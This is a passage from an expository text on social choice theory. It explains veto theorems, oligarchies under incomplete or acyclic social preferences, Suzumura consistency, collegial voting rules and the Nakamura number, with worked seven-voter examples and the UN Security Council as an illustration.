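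To prove the converse, we divide a decisive coalition into two parts and show that one of them is decisive. Suppose the first part cannot force x above y. Then in some profile all its members prefer x to y, but society finds y at least as good as x. We place z below x for everyone in the coalition, and also below y for everyone in the second part. The whole coalition prefers x to z, so decisiveness coherence makes society strictly prefer y to z. Only the members of the second part need to prefer y to z, since everyone else can rank the two either way. So the second part is decisive for y over z, and as in Gibbard's proof, this power extends to every pair. Repeating the division eventually leaves one decisive person.

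Decisiveness coherence is much weaker than transitivity and does not even prevent cycles. Suppose Ann is a dictator, and whenever she is indifferent among x, y and z, the rule puts x above y, y above z and z above x. The rule still satisfies decisiveness coherence, because the cycle appears only when Ann has no strict preference. If we allow only rankings without ties, the difference between the two conditions disappears, because society's preference then always matches the dictator's.

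If we replace "at least as good as" with strict social preference in decisiveness coherence, we get exactly the condition needed for an oligarchy. So the difference between one ruler and several depends on whether society must rank y above z when y ties with x and everyone prefers x to z. The couple choosing a holiday both prefer x to z but disagree about y against each of them. Under Sen's rule, y ties with x, so decisiveness coherence would put y above z. But one partner ranks y last, and her veto keeps y and z tied.

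### Leaving pairs unranked

All these results assume completeness, meaning that society compares every pair of alternatives. This is open to doubt even for one person. Duddy and Piggins quote Robert Aumann's 1962 remark that completeness is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and they think the case against it is, if anything, stronger for groups.

Weymark kept transitivity in full, including for ties, but dropped completeness. He proved that with at least three options and a finite group, any such rule that works on every profile and satisfies weak Pareto and independence has exactly one oligarchy. If an oligarch strictly prefers x to y, society either ranks x above y or leaves them unranked. Unlike in Gibbard's theorem, it cannot declare a tie. If two oligarchs have opposite strict preferences over a pair, society leaves that pair unranked.

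Full transitivity rules out the tie. Suppose Ann belongs to the smallest decisive coalition and prefers x to y, but society finds y at least as good as x. We add an option w that everyone in the coalition ranks below x. Society then strictly prefers x to w, so by transitivity it strictly prefers y to w. But Ann and everyone outside the coalition can rank w above y, so a smaller coalition without Ann has forced y above w. This is impossible because the original coalition was the smallest decisive one. Quasi-transitivity would not be enough here, because it applies only to chains of strict preferences, and this chain begins with a possible tie.

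The result is no more democratic than Gibbard's, but it allows a natural rule that treats everyone equally. Under the strong Pareto rule, society ranks x at least as good as y if and only if everyone does. Two options tie only when everyone is indifferent between them, and they are unranked when two people have opposite strict preferences. Weymark proved that this is the only transitive rule that works on every profile and satisfies independence, anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity makes everyone an oligarch, so if anyone prefers y to x, society cannot rank x at least as good as y. If no one prefers y to x, everyone ranks x at least as good as y, and by strong Pareto society does too.

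Smaller oligarchies can have a complicated internal structure. *Arrovian juntas* describes a rule for three people, whom we can call Ann, Ben and Cal, in which Ann and Ben decide together. If Ben is indifferent, Ann decides alone, but if Ann is indifferent, Ben and Cal decide together.

### Tied or unranked

A tie is a judgement that two options are equally good, while an unranked pair is one on which society has reached no judgement. We can tell them apart by improving one option slightly. Suppose one partner prefers a beach holiday and the other prefers the mountains, and the travel agent takes £10 off the beach holiday. Both prefer the cheaper beach holiday to the original, but the second partner still prefers the mountains. If the two holidays had been equally good, the discount should have made the beach holiday better than the mountains. Duddy and Piggins note that philosophers often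 use this "small improvement argument" to support incompleteness.

By this test, most of the ties under Sen's rule are really unranked pairs. But whether a pair is called tied or unranked may make no difference when the partners have to choose only once, from one menu. The strong version of Sen's rule and the strong Pareto rule always have the same strict preferences, so they leave the same options undefeated. Weymark similarly points out that under any oligarchy, if no individual is indifferent between any two options, it does not matter for this purpose whether the oligarchs' disagreements produce ties or unranked pairs.

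The label does matter if the group wants to say that its choice is at least as good as every alternative. For the seven people, all three options meet this standard under Sen's rule, but none does under the strong Pareto rule. They can still choose any of the three, since no other option defeats it. A tie supports picking by lot, while an unranked pair may give the group more reason to keep talking or look for a new option, if it has time.

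### Suzumura consistency and the number of options

Whether two alternatives are tied or unranked can also matter over a series of choices. Under the five-vote rule, y is above z and z is above x, while x and y tie. If the group has y, it should be willing to exchange it for x, because they are equally good. It should then pay a little to move from x to z, and a little more to move from z to y, which leaves it with y again but less money. Suzumura consistency rules out the cycles of preference that make this possible. If we leave x and y unranked, the relation is Suzumura-consistent, and the group's preferences do not support the first exchange.

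This protects the group only if it does not switch between unranked options. Otherwise, the couple could still exchange the discounted beach holiday for the mountains, and then the mountains for the beach holiday at full price.

Suzumura proved in 1976 that a relation can be extended to a complete ordering that keeps all its strict preferences if and only if it satisfies his condition. A group whose preferences are Suzumura-consistent can therefore rank the remaining pairs later. In the example, it would have to put y above x.

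Bossert and Suzumura asked in 2008 which rules always give a Suzumura-consistent preference when neither completeness nor transitivity is required. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice*, report that the strong Pareto rule is the only such rule that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and neutrality when there are at least as many options as people. With fewer options than people, other rules also qualify.

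For three options, one of these other rules ranks x above y when more than twice as many people strictly prefer x to y as strictly prefer y to x. Two options tie if everyone is indifferent between them, and all other pairs are unranked. For the seven people, the rule ranks y above z and z above x, both by 5 to 2, and leaves x and y unranked. Only y is undefeated, so the rule gives an answer where the strong Pareto rule gives none. No single person has a veto under this rule.

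This rule is consistent because it cannot produce a cycle through all three options with at least one strict step. Anyone who strictly agrees with one step of such a cycle must strictly disagree with another, because their own ranking has no cycle. Each person therefore agrees with at most twice as many steps as they disagree with, so the group's total agreements are at most twice its total disagreements. But each strict step would have more than twice as many supporters as opponents, and a tied step would have neither, so the total would exceed that limit.

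With more options, a cycle can be longer and the rule has to demand a larger majority. For m options, the supporters must outnumber the opponents by more than m − 1 to 1. If nobody is indifferent, seven people need the following votes to rank one option above another:

| Number of options | Votes needed out of seven |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 |
| 7 or more | 7 |

With seven options the rule becomes the strong Pareto rule, the only one that Bossert and Suzumura's theorem allows at that number. Bossert and colleagues note that elections usually have far more voters than candidates, so the more favourable case applies to them. But even with three candidates, this rule ranks one above another only if more than two thirds of the voters do, and many elections are closer than that.

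### Preferences that come in degrees

Duddy and Piggins call an unranked pair "hard" incompleteness. Their degrees of social preference are a "soft" version, because a degree between 0 and 1 means it is neither wholly true nor wholly false that society prefers x to y. Weymark's theorem is the special case in which only 0 and 1 are allowed.

The proportional rule, which gives everyone only a weak veto, satisfies some graded versions of transitivity but not others. A strict version requires the degree for x over z to be at least the smaller of the degrees for x over y and y over z. For the seven people, those two degrees are 4/7 and 5/7, so the degree for x over z would have to be at least 4/7. Only two people prefer x to z, so the degree is 2/7 and the proportional rule violates this version.

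A milder version, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with 0 as the minimum. It requires 4/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 2/7, so the rule passes. When nobody is indifferent, the proportional rule always passes, because a group of four and a group of five out of seven must share at least two members, who prefer x to z. In Gibbard's proof an overlap like this had to be decisive, but here it guarantees only a degree equal to its share of the group.

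Under the milder version, two positive degrees can give 0, as 0.4 and 0.4 do, which allows weak vetoes. This also matters when Duddy and Piggins require full transitivity and a graded form of completeness. If two positive degrees can never give 0, there must be a dictator, as in Arrow's theorem. Otherwise, some rules that meet the requirements treat everyone alike.

The milder version achieves this because it requires very little. If each step in a chain has degree 5/7, it guarantees a degree of 3/7 over two steps, 1/7 over three and nothing over four. It even allows the seven people's majority cycle.

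## Acyclicity and the theorems on veto-holders

Gibbard's proof does not work for acyclic preferences, because society can prefer x to y and y to z but still rank x and z as tied. A group choosing among few options can therefore use a fairly ordinary voting rule without having an oligarchy.

The rule that requires five votes out of seven is one example. It leaves only y undefeated for the seven people, whereas Sen's rule leaves all three options tied.

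With three options, the five-vote rule never produces a cycle, whatever the seven people's rankings. Each of a cycle's three steps would need at least five votes, or 15 in total. But a person's ranking can agree with at most two of the steps, so seven people can supply at most 14 votes.

The rule also settles far more comparisons than unanimity does. If coin tosses decide the seven people's preferences between x and y, at least five agree about 45% of the time, and all seven agree about 1.6% of the time. If each person independently has a 95% chance of preferring x to y, the chance that at least five prefer x is over 99%, and the chance that all seven do is about 70%.

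A fourth option is enough to break the rule. Suppose the seven people have these rankings:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | w, x, y, z |
| 2 | x, y, z, w |
| 2 | y, z, w, x |
| 1 | z, w, x, y |

Society now prefers w to x by 5 to 2, x to y by 5 to 2, y to z by 6 to 1, and z to w by 5 to 2, so every option loses to another.

### Rotating the rankings

Each ranking in the table is the one above it with the first option moved to the end. Blau and Deb (1977), in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto*, showed that many other rules have the same weakness. Their theorem is about groups with a veto. A group has a veto if, whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y, society cannot strictly prefer y to x.

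Suppose a rule returns a complete and acyclic social preference for every profile and satisfies independence, neutrality and monotonicity. Then if we split the people into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto. The theorem does not assume weak Pareto.

To prove it, suppose that none of the groups has a veto, and let G be any one of them. Then in some profile all of G's members strictly prefer x to y, but society strictly prefers y to x. By monotonicity, society still prefers y to x if we change the profile so that everyone outside G does too. By independence and neutrality, the same holds for every pair of options, so whenever everyone outside G prefers one option to another, society does too, even if everyone in G disagrees.

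We pick one option for each group and arrange these options in a circle. Each group starts its ranking at a different option and follows the circle round, so it agrees with every step except the one from its last option back to its first. Each step therefore has one group against it and everybody else in favour. If no group had a veto, society would prefer each option to the next all the way round. Acyclicity rules out such a cycle, so one of the groups must have a veto.

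The proof needs a separate option for each group, so there can be no more groups than options. Holliday and Kelley state the theorem with this "at most" condition, but Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, write "at least". The five-vote rule shows that "at least" is wrong. With three options the rule meets all the conditions, but when the seven people are split into three pairs and a single person, none of these four groups has a veto.

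Holliday and Pacuit also observe that the theorem still holds if acyclicity is weakened to the requirement that some option on the full list is always undefeated. If there are more options than groups, everybody can rank the extra ones at the bottom, where they lose to every option in the circle, so no option is undefeated. A group therefore does not escape the theorem by giving up consistency on smaller menus and asking only for a choice from the full list.

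### From groups to single people

When there are at least as many options as people, each person can be counted as a separate group, so at least one person has a veto. If the rule also treats everyone alike, then everyone has a veto.

When there are fewer options than people, the theorem limits how large the smallest blocking group can be. With three options, seven people can be split into groups of three, two and two, and at least one of these groups must have a veto. If the rule treats people alike, any three people must then be able to block, because a pair with a veto keeps it when a third person joins. The five-vote rule gives any three people exactly this power, because if they prefer x to y, only four people are left who could prefer y to x. With four to six options, any two people must be able to block, and with seven or more, any one person must.

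These blocking groups can be a small part of a large electorate. Holliday and Pacuit give the example of five candidates and an electorate split into five equal groups. If the rule treats voters alike, any fifth of the electorate has a veto, so a candidate whom exactly 80% of voters prefer to a rival does not defeat that rival. Holliday and Kelley consider the required majorities impractically high for many elections with more than a few candidates.

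If a group tries to avoid this by keeping its list of options short and raising the quota only when the list grows, the comparison of two options depends on what else is on the ballot. In the seven-person example, y defeats z by 5 to 2. If somebody nominates w, the quota has to rise to six, and y and z then tie although nobody has changed their mind about them.

Holliday and Pacuit prove that if the comparison between two candidates may not depend on the rest of the ballot, some voter has a veto however few candidates are running. When there are as many candidates as voters, Blau and Deb's theorem gives some voter a veto. If all but two of those candidates withdraw, the comparison between the remaining two cannot change, so she keeps her veto over them. Neutrality then gives her the same veto over any other pair. The five-vote rule avoids a veto-holder only on the assumption that there will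 never be more than three options.

### When the veto-holder does not mind

If nobody is ever indifferent, the groups with vetoes determine the whole rule, because society prefers x to y exactly when the group that prefers y has no veto. If people can be indifferent, the rule also depends on who has power over x and y when the veto-holder is indifferent between them.

Suppose there are at least as many options as people, and Ann has a veto. When Ann is indifferent, the result depends on the others, and the rule for them satisfies the same conditions as before. So one of them, Ben, has a veto whenever Ann is indifferent. A third person has one when both are indifferent, and so on down to the last person. Blau and Deb call this a veto structure and describe it as a hierarchy that includes everyone.

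A weighted vote can produce such a hierarchy. Suppose Ann has four votes, Ben has two, and Cal and Dee have one each. An option defeats another if it gets more votes, and people who are indifferent abstain. Ben, Cal and Dee have four votes between them, which is only enough to tie with Ann.

This rule is acyclic for any number of options. If there were a cycle of strict social preferences, Ann could not oppose any step in it, since her opposition would prevent that step. Her own ranking has no cycle, so she would have to be indifferent among all the options in the social cycle. The same reasoning would then apply to Ben, then Cal, then Dee. But if all four are indifferent, no option gets any votes, so there is no strict social preference among these options.

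The hierarchy also helps with infinitely many options, where an acyclic preference can rise for ever without reaching a best option. Blau and Deb prove that, under their conditions, social preference cannot rise for ever if no member's preference does. If it did, Ann could not oppose any step. Her own ranking cannot rise for ever, so from some point on she would be indifferent to every step. Ben would then become indifferent too, and eventually so would everyone else. A neutral rule has to declare a tie when everyone is indifferent, so the rise would stop.

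### Close votes and positive responsiveness

Under a positively responsive rule, one person's switch breaks a tie. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that any such rule satisfying weak Pareto and independence has a veto-holder when there are at least four people and at least three options, even if we require only acyclicity instead of quasi-transitivity.

This result needs only three options, however many people there are, and does not assume neutrality. The weighted vote shows that the veto-holder need not be a dictator. Any extra support breaks a tie under that rule, but the other three can always together force a tie with Ann.

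Suppose a neutral rule treats all seven people alike. If three people prefer x, three prefer y and one is indifferent, nothing distinguishes the two options, so they must tie. If the indifferent person then comes to prefer x, positive responsiveness requires society to prefer x too. A 4 to 3 vote therefore wins, which is majority rule, and the cycle returns. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein's theorem shows that giving people unequal power does not solve the problem unless somebody gets a veto.

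### Rules that favour some options

Many real voting rules are not neutral. A club may require a simple majority to elect a treasurer but near-unanimity to sell the clubhouse. Without neutrality, a group's power can differ from one pair of options to the next, and someone may have a veto over some pairs but not others.

Ferejohn and Fishburn (1977), in *Representations of Binary Decision Rules by Generalized Decisiveness Structures*, suggested a way to describe such rules. For each pair of options, they list which combinations of supporters and opponents lead society to prefer the first option to the second. A list of decisive coalitions would leave out too much. Under majority rule, for example, two people out of seven are not decisive, but they prevail if the other five are indifferent.

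We can use these lists to check for cycles. Suppose we arrange some options in a circle and, for each step from one option to the next, choose a combination of supporters and opponents that makes society prefer the first to the second. The rule produces a cycle if people can have rankings that fit all these choices. They can as long as each person either supports at least one step and opposes at least one, or is indifferent to all of them. Banks (1995), in *Acyclic social choice from finite sets*, shows that Blau and Deb's theorem follows from Ferejohn and Fishburn's general result on acyclic rules.

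Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, dropped neutrality and monotonicity and kept only acyclicity and Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto. They proved that if there are more options than people, with m options and n people, somebody has a veto over at least (m − n + 1)(m − 1) of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of options. The pairs are ordered because stopping society from ranking x above y is a different power from stopping it from ranking y above x.

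With seven people and ten options, somebody can veto at least 4 × 9 = 36 of the 90 ordered pairs, or 40%. With seven people and 100 options, the minimum is 9,306 of 9,900, or 94%. For n people and m options, the guaranteed share is (m − n + 1)/m, which approaches 1 as m grows.

The argument again uses a circle. Suppose that for each person we can find a pair of options on which the others can overrule her, and that these pairs fit on one circle as separate steps. We add at least one step on which everyone agrees, which society follows by weak Pareto. Each person then disagrees with at least one step and agrees with at least one, so everyone can have a consistent ranking while society has a cycle. To prevent this, an acyclic rule must give people so many vetoes that the remaining pairs cannot fit together on a circle. The step on which everyone agrees is also why there must be more options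 than people.

The bound cannot be improved. Suppose there are seven people and ten options, six of which are favoured. A favoured option defeats another option if at least six people prefer it, while each of the four others needs all seven votes. In a cycle of strict social preferences, at most six steps start from favoured options. Each of these has at most one opponent, and the other steps have none. At least one of the seven people must therefore agree with every step, which is impossible. So the rule is acyclic, and each person can veto exactly the 36 pairs in which one of the four non-favoured options would defeat another option.

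### How thinly a group can spread the veto

Under this rule, no single person can stop a favoured option, but any two people together can stop any option from defeating any other. This follows from keeping individual vetoes to the minimum. If the others could overrule two people at a single step, the circle would need one step fewer, leaving room for a cycle. So limiting each person to vetoing the minimum number of pairs of options gives every group of two or more people a veto over all pairs.

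Large electorates usually have far more voters than options, so Blair and Pollak's theorem does not apply to individual voters. David Kelsey's *Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extended their result and Blau and Deb's to vetoes held by groups, which removes the need for more options than people.

The circle argument also works for groups. If a thousand voters face ten options, we can split them into five groups of 200. For each group, we look for a pair on which the others can overrule all its members at once. If these pairs fit on a circle with at least one unanimous step, society has a cycle. Blair and Pollak's formula, with five groups in place of n people, gives 6 × 9 = 54. So one of the groups can veto at least 54 of the 90 ordered pairs, although no single voter needs to have a veto.

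### Vetoes under Suzumura consistency

Society may also leave pairs unranked, which gives a veto-holder another way to block. Bossert and colleagues allowed for this by dropping completeness and replacing acyclicity with Suzumura consistency. They kept independence and neutrality, and used a version of monotonicity under which, if society ranks x at least as high as y, it still does so when x gains support. They also required the rule to produce a strict social preference in at least one profile, since a rule that always produces a tie satisfies all the other conditions.

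When there are at least as many options as people, they found that somebody has a power stronger than an ordinary veto. If she strictly prefers x to y, society cannot judge y at least as good as x, so it must either rank x above y or leave the two unranked. Everybody has this power under the strong Pareto rule.

Their proof begins with the same rotation. Suppose nobody has this power. Then, for each person, society sometimes finds y at least as good as x although she prefers x. By monotonicity, it also does so when everyone else prefers y. If each person starts her ranking at a different option in a circle, only one person opposes each step, so society finds every option at least as good as the next. Suzumura consistency does not allow a strict preference anywhere in such a circle, so all the steps are ties. Two options therefore tie whenever one person disagrees about them with everyone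 else.

Take a profile in which society strictly prefers x to y, and move a third option z to the bottom of Ann's ranking and the top of everyone else's. Ann now disagrees with all the others about how z compares with x and with y, so z ties with both. Then x is above y, y ties with z, and z ties with x, which violates Suzumura consistency.

Like Blau and Deb's theorem, this result requires at least as many options as people. Suppose seven people have at most six options and rank one above another only if at least six of them prefer it, leaving all other pairs unranked. This rule meets Bossert and colleagues' conditions, yet no single person can block the other six.

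### Is a partial veto as bad as an oligarchy?

A veto-holder has less power than a small oligarchy because she can block a strict preference but may be unable to impose one. Two oligarchs who agree can overrule the other five people on anything. Ann's four votes cannot defeat an option that Ben, Cal and Dee all prefer, though she wins if any one of them sides with her.

If her veto covers every pair, her favourite option is undefeated on every menu that includes it, whatever anyone else wants. The group might choose something else, but it cannot rule her favourite out. A veto over only some pairs gives her this guarantee only if it covers every pair in which another option could otherwise defeat her favourite. Under the rule with six favoured options, six votes are enough for a favoured option to defeat the option the seventh person likes best.

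So it matters more which pairs a veto covers than how many. If each partner in the restaurant can stop the others from changing her working hours, most people would call that a right. A committee member who can stop any proposal from defeating the status quo has a veto over only a small share of all pairs, but those may be the only pairs the committee ever votes on.

Vetoes also cannot conflict with each other, whereas stronger rights can. Sen's liberal paradox (1970) shows that giving two people the power to decide even a single pair each can produce a cycle. Suppose Ann can decide that x is better than y, and Ben can decide that z is better than w. If Ann ranks the options w, x, y, z and Ben ranks them y, z, w, x, both prefer y to z and w to x. Society then prefers x to y, y to z, z to w and w to x, which is a cycle. If Ann and Ben had only vetoes, society could avoid the cycle by declaring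 x tied with y and z tied with w.

This defence works best when the vetoes are few and the group can choose which pairs they cover. Blair and Pollak's theorem implies that the group has little such choice when there are many options. Seven people can divide 70 coins among themselves in 218,618,940 ways. Under any acyclic rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, one of the seven can veto all but about three in every hundred million ordered pairs of divisions. She needs far less power than that to protect her private concerns, and for questions of distribution like this one, her power is hardly different from a full veto.

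## Collegial rules and the Nakamura number

With seven voters, the five-vote rule never produces a cycle among three options, but it can among four. To find how many options another voting rule can handle without a cycle, we can describe the rule by the coalitions that are large or powerful enough to win a vote. Game theorists call this description a simple game.

Society strictly prefers x to y if every member of some winning coalition does. If no winning coalition unanimously prefers either option, the two tie. A winning coalition still wins when more people join it, and any two winning coalitions share a member, as any two decisive coalitions must. Under the five-vote rule, the winning coalitions are the 29 groups with at least five members.

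Not every rule fits this description. Ferejohn and Fishburn show that a rule fits if it is neutral and the social preference for x over y depends only on who prefers x to y, not on whether the others oppose x or are indifferent. Ordinary majority voting fails the second condition, because a minority can win if enough others are indifferent. In the simple-game version of majority rule, an option needs the support of more than half of the whole group.

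Under a rule of this kind, a person has a veto exactly when she belongs to every winning coalition. If she does, no winning coalition can agree on y over x while she prefers x. Otherwise, a winning coalition that excludes her can overrule her. The collegium is the set of people who belong to every winning coalition, and a rule is collegial if this set is not empty.

### Brown's theorem

The economist Donald Brown proved in 1975 that an acyclic rule must be collegial if there are at least as many options as people.

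To see why, suppose that nobody belongs to every decisive coalition, so each person is left out of at least one. We arrange one option per person in a circle and assign each person a different step from one option to the next. Each person ranks the first option in a step above the second, except in her own step, where she ranks the second above the first. For any given person, everyone in a decisive coalition that leaves her out prefers the first option in her step to the second, so society does too. This holds for every step, so society's preferences form a cycle.

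This proof does not use independence, neutrality or monotonicity, all of which Blau and Deb needed for their theorem on vetoes. But Brown's conclusion is weaker, because without neutrality a member of the collegium may have no veto over some pairs. Under the rule with six favoured options, for example, only the whole group is decisive for every pair, because the other four options need all seven votes. So all seven people belong to the collegium, but none of them can block a favoured option that the other six prefer.

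### Overlaps that need not win

Gibbard's theorem depends on the fact that, under quasi-transitivity, the overlap of two decisive coalitions is itself decisive. Under acyclicity the decisive coalitions must still have a member in common if there are enough options, but the people they have in common may be unable to win by themselves. Mathematicians have names for the families of coalitions that result:

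| Social preference | Condition on the decisive coalitions | Name of the family | People in every decisive coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | Overlaps are decisive, and so is one side of every two-way split of the group | Ultrafilter | A dictator |
| Complete and quasi-transitive | Overlaps are decisive | Filter | An oligarchy |
| Acyclic, with enough options | All of them share a member | Prefilter | A collegium |

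Bossert and Suzumura credit Hansson with the results for ultrafilters and filters. Conversely, Kumabe and Mihara (2007) note in *Computability of simple games* that for rules based on winning coalitions, a prefilter always gives an acyclic social preference, however many options there are. A member of the collegium agrees with every strict social preference, so a social cycle would also be a cycle in her own ranking.

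With three people there are three ultrafilters, seven filters and ten prefilters. In each of the three prefilters that are not filters, one person, say Ann, wins with the support of either of the others. Suppose Ann ranks the options x, y, z, Ben ranks them z, x, y, and Cal ranks them y, z, x. Society prefers x to y, as Ann and Ben do, and y to z, as Ann and Cal do. But x ties with z, because only Ann prefers x. Ann can veto any social preference, but she is not a dictator because she needs one ally to win.

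### The Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has a collegium that is not an oligarchy. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a resolution on anything except procedure needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A winning coalition therefore consists of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones.

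Each permanent member has a veto, but the five cannot pass anything alone. If all of them prefer x to y and all ten elected members prefer y to x, neither group is a winning coalition, and the options tie. If the five were an oligarchy, x would win. Any seven elected members can also block a resolution, because only eight votes remain.

The Council's strict preferences need not be transitive. Suppose the members have these rankings:

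| Members | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 permanent | x, y, z |
| 4 elected | z, x, y |
| 4 elected | y, z, x |
| 2 elected | z, y, x |

The permanent members and the first four elected members prefer x to y, which makes nine votes. The permanent members and the next four prefer y to z, which also makes nine. But only the five permanent members prefer x to z. The other ten prefer z to x but cannot win without the permanent members, so x and z tie.

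If z is the current policy, a proposal to replace it with x fails by five votes to ten. But the Council can replace z with y and then y with x, with nine votes each time. Acyclicity guarantees that this process never returns to a policy the Council has already replaced, but the president of the Council may still be able to affect the result by choosing which proposal comes first.

Without the permanent members' veto, a threshold of nine votes out of fifteen would allow cycles, even with three options. If five members rank the options x, y, z, another five rank them y, z, x, and the last five rank them z, x, y, then x defeats y, y defeats z, and z defeats x, each by ten votes to five. To rule out cycles among five options without a veto, the Council would have to require thirteen votes, and any three members could then block a proposal.

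### Counting the coalitions that have nobody in common

Brown's theorem gives a number of options at which a rule without a collegium must produce cycles for some rankings, but cycles may begin with far fewer. A theorem published in 1979 by the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura gives the exact limit. The Nakamura number of a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common, and it is infinite if the rule has a collegium. A rule based on winning coalitions avoids cycles for all rankings exactly when there are fewer options than this number.

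Suppose first that there are fewer options than the Nakamura number but society's preference has a cycle. A winning coalition supports each step of the cycle, and the cycle has at most as many steps as there are options. There are therefore fewer of these coalitions than the Nakamura number, so somebody belongs to all of them. That person agrees with every step, which is impossible because her ranking has no cycle.

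Now suppose that the Nakamura number is k and there are at least k options. We choose k winning coalitions with no common member, arrange k of the options in a circle, and assign one coalition to each step from an option to the next. Everyone is missing from at least one coalition, so we can give each person a ranking that puts every option above the next one except at a single step whose coalition excludes her. All the members of each coalition then prefer the first option in their step to the second, so society's preferences form a cycle. If everyone ranks any remaining options below these k, every option on the full menu is defeated.

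For the five-vote rule, three winning coalitions always share a member, because each leaves out at most two people and three of them leave out at most six. Four winning coalitions can leave out all seven people, in groups of two, two, two and one:

| People left out | Size of the coalition | Step that the coalition supports | Ranking of the people left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | z over w | w, x, y, z |
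| 2 | 5 | w over x | x, y, z, w |
| 2 | 5 | x over y | y, z, w, x |
| 1 | 6 | y over z | z, w, x, y |

The Nakamura number is therefore 4, and these are the same rankings that produced a cycle when the seven people added a fourth option.

Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979), in *On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game*, gave a simpler proof in which everyone has a complete ranking without ties, so the limit applies even when no one has inconsistent preferences or is indifferent between two options.

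If a rule has no collegium, its Nakamura number is at most one more than the size of its smallest winning coalition. Suppose, for example, that Ann, Ben and Cal form a winning coalition. Since no one belongs to every winning coalition, there is one without Ann, one without Ben and one without Cal. These coalitions and the original have no member in common, so the Nakamura number is at most 4.

### How high the quota has to be

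Suppose a rule requires q votes from a group of n people. Each winning coalition can leave out at most n − q people, so k winning coalitions can have no member in common exactly when k(n − q) is at least n. The Nakamura number is the smallest such k, which is n/(n − q) rounded up. *Bounds for the Nakamura Number* (Freixas and Kurz, 2017) credits this formula to Ferejohn and Grether (1974) and Peleg (1978).

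For m options to be safe from cycles, m must be less than n/(n − q), or equivalently, q must be greater than n(m − 1)/m.

| Rule | Votes needed | Nakamura number | Largest safe number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Simple majority of 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of 99 | 66 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-thirds of 100 | 67 | 4 | 3 |
| Five-vote rule for 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest quota that makes ten options safe for 7 | 7 | Infinite | No limit |
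| Lowest quota that makes ten options safe for 1,000 | 901 | 11 | 10 |

Raising the quota from just over half to exactly two-thirds does not increase the number of options for which cycles are ruled out. If 99 people use a quota of 66, three groups of 33 can still produce a cycle among three options, as they can under majority rule, but a quota of 67 prevents this.

Majority rule cannot produce a cycle with four voters and three options, because a majority of four is three-quarters of the group. This holds only if abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If only the votes cast count, one person can abstain throughout while the other three produce a cycle by 2 votes to 1.

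### What a safe quota protects

The quota has to rise with the number of options because, with m options, the one with the most first places is guaranteed only n/m of them. Up to n(m − 1)/m people may therefore rank something else first. If the quota is greater than n(m − 1)/m, these people are always too few to defeat that option.

It does so even if everyone else ranks that option last. Under the five-vote rule, if three people rank y first and the other four rank it last, y is undefeated, even though a majority prefers each of the other two options to it. With 1,000 people and ten options, the safe quota is 901, so an option that 100 people rank first and 900 rank last is undefeated. A group that wants to avoid such results must accept some risk of cycles.

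Kumabe and Mihara use a more general version of this argument in their paper on cyclic preferences. They reject an option whenever every member of some winning coalition prefers another option to it, even if the members disagree about which one. Under the five-vote rule, the seven people in the original example would reject x and z, because five people prefer another option to each of them. They would keep y, because only four people prefer another option to it.

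This test has the same limit as Nakamura's, although it seems likely to reject every option more often. If the group rejected every option, each option would have a winning coalition of people dissatisfied with it. With fewer options than the Nakamura number, these coalitions would share a member, who would be dissatisfied with every option. That is impossible if she has a favourite, even if her preferences among the other options form a cycle.

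### Why there must be standoffs

A high quota also produces standoffs, in which the group divides into two sides and neither can win. Kumabe and Mihara (2008), in *The Nakamura numbers for computable simple games*, show that every rule that has no collegium and has a Nakamura number greater than 3 allows standoffs.

Suppose a rule has no collegium and, whenever the voters split into two sides, one side wins. Take a winning coalition that includes Ann and would lose if any member left. Since the remaining members lose without Ann, she and everyone outside the coalition form a second winning coalition. These two coalitions share only Ann. Because the rule has no collegium, some third winning coalition excludes her. The three coalitions have no common member, so the Nakamura number is at most 3, and three options are enough for a cycle.

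A collegium solves this problem only if it consists of a dictator. If Ann belongs to every winning coalition, everyone else together cannot defeat her, so a rule without standoffs must let her win alone. With three or more options, dictatorship is therefore the only rule based on winning coalitions that avoids both cycles and standoffs. Gibbard complained that large oligarchies produce too many ties, and a milder form of his complaint applies to every acyclic rule of this kind without a dictator.

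The ties can also be hard to break. Mas-Colell and Sonnenschein showed that an acyclic rule must give some voter a veto if one person's switch is always enough to break a tie. *Limits of acyclic voting* (Duggan 2016) obtains a similar result from a much weaker requirement. With three or more options, every acyclic rule that satisfies independence and the Pareto condition either gives some voter a veto or has ties that remain when about a third of all voters reverse their preference in the same direction.

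Suppose 300 people use a quota of 201, the lowest that rules out cycles among three options. If 100 prefer x to y and 200 prefer y to x, the options tie. If 100 people then switch from y to x, x has 200 votes and the options still tie. A group might accept this for changes to its constitution, but it seems a poor way to choose among three candidates.

### Different quotas for different options

A group can make better use of its votes by giving some options a lower quota than others. Ishikawa and Nakamura report a theorem of I. Polishchuk for rules under which each option has its own quota for defeating the others. The size of the group minus an option's quota is the number of people who can withhold their support without preventing that option from defeating another. An undefeated option always exists exactly when these numbers, added up over all the options, total less than the size of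 the group.

With seven people, the quotas can therefore allow at most six dissenters in total across the options. The five-vote rule reaches this limit by allowing two dissenters for each of three options. The group can add a fourth option and keep these quotas if the new option needs all seven votes. Alternatively, one option could need only a simple majority, which allows three dissenters, and three others could need six votes each, which allows one dissenter for each. The rule with six favoured options also reaches the limit, with one dissenter allowed for each.

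However, before the vote, the group has to decide which options should have a low quota, and members who expect their preferences to differ will disagree about that too.

### Votes with different weights

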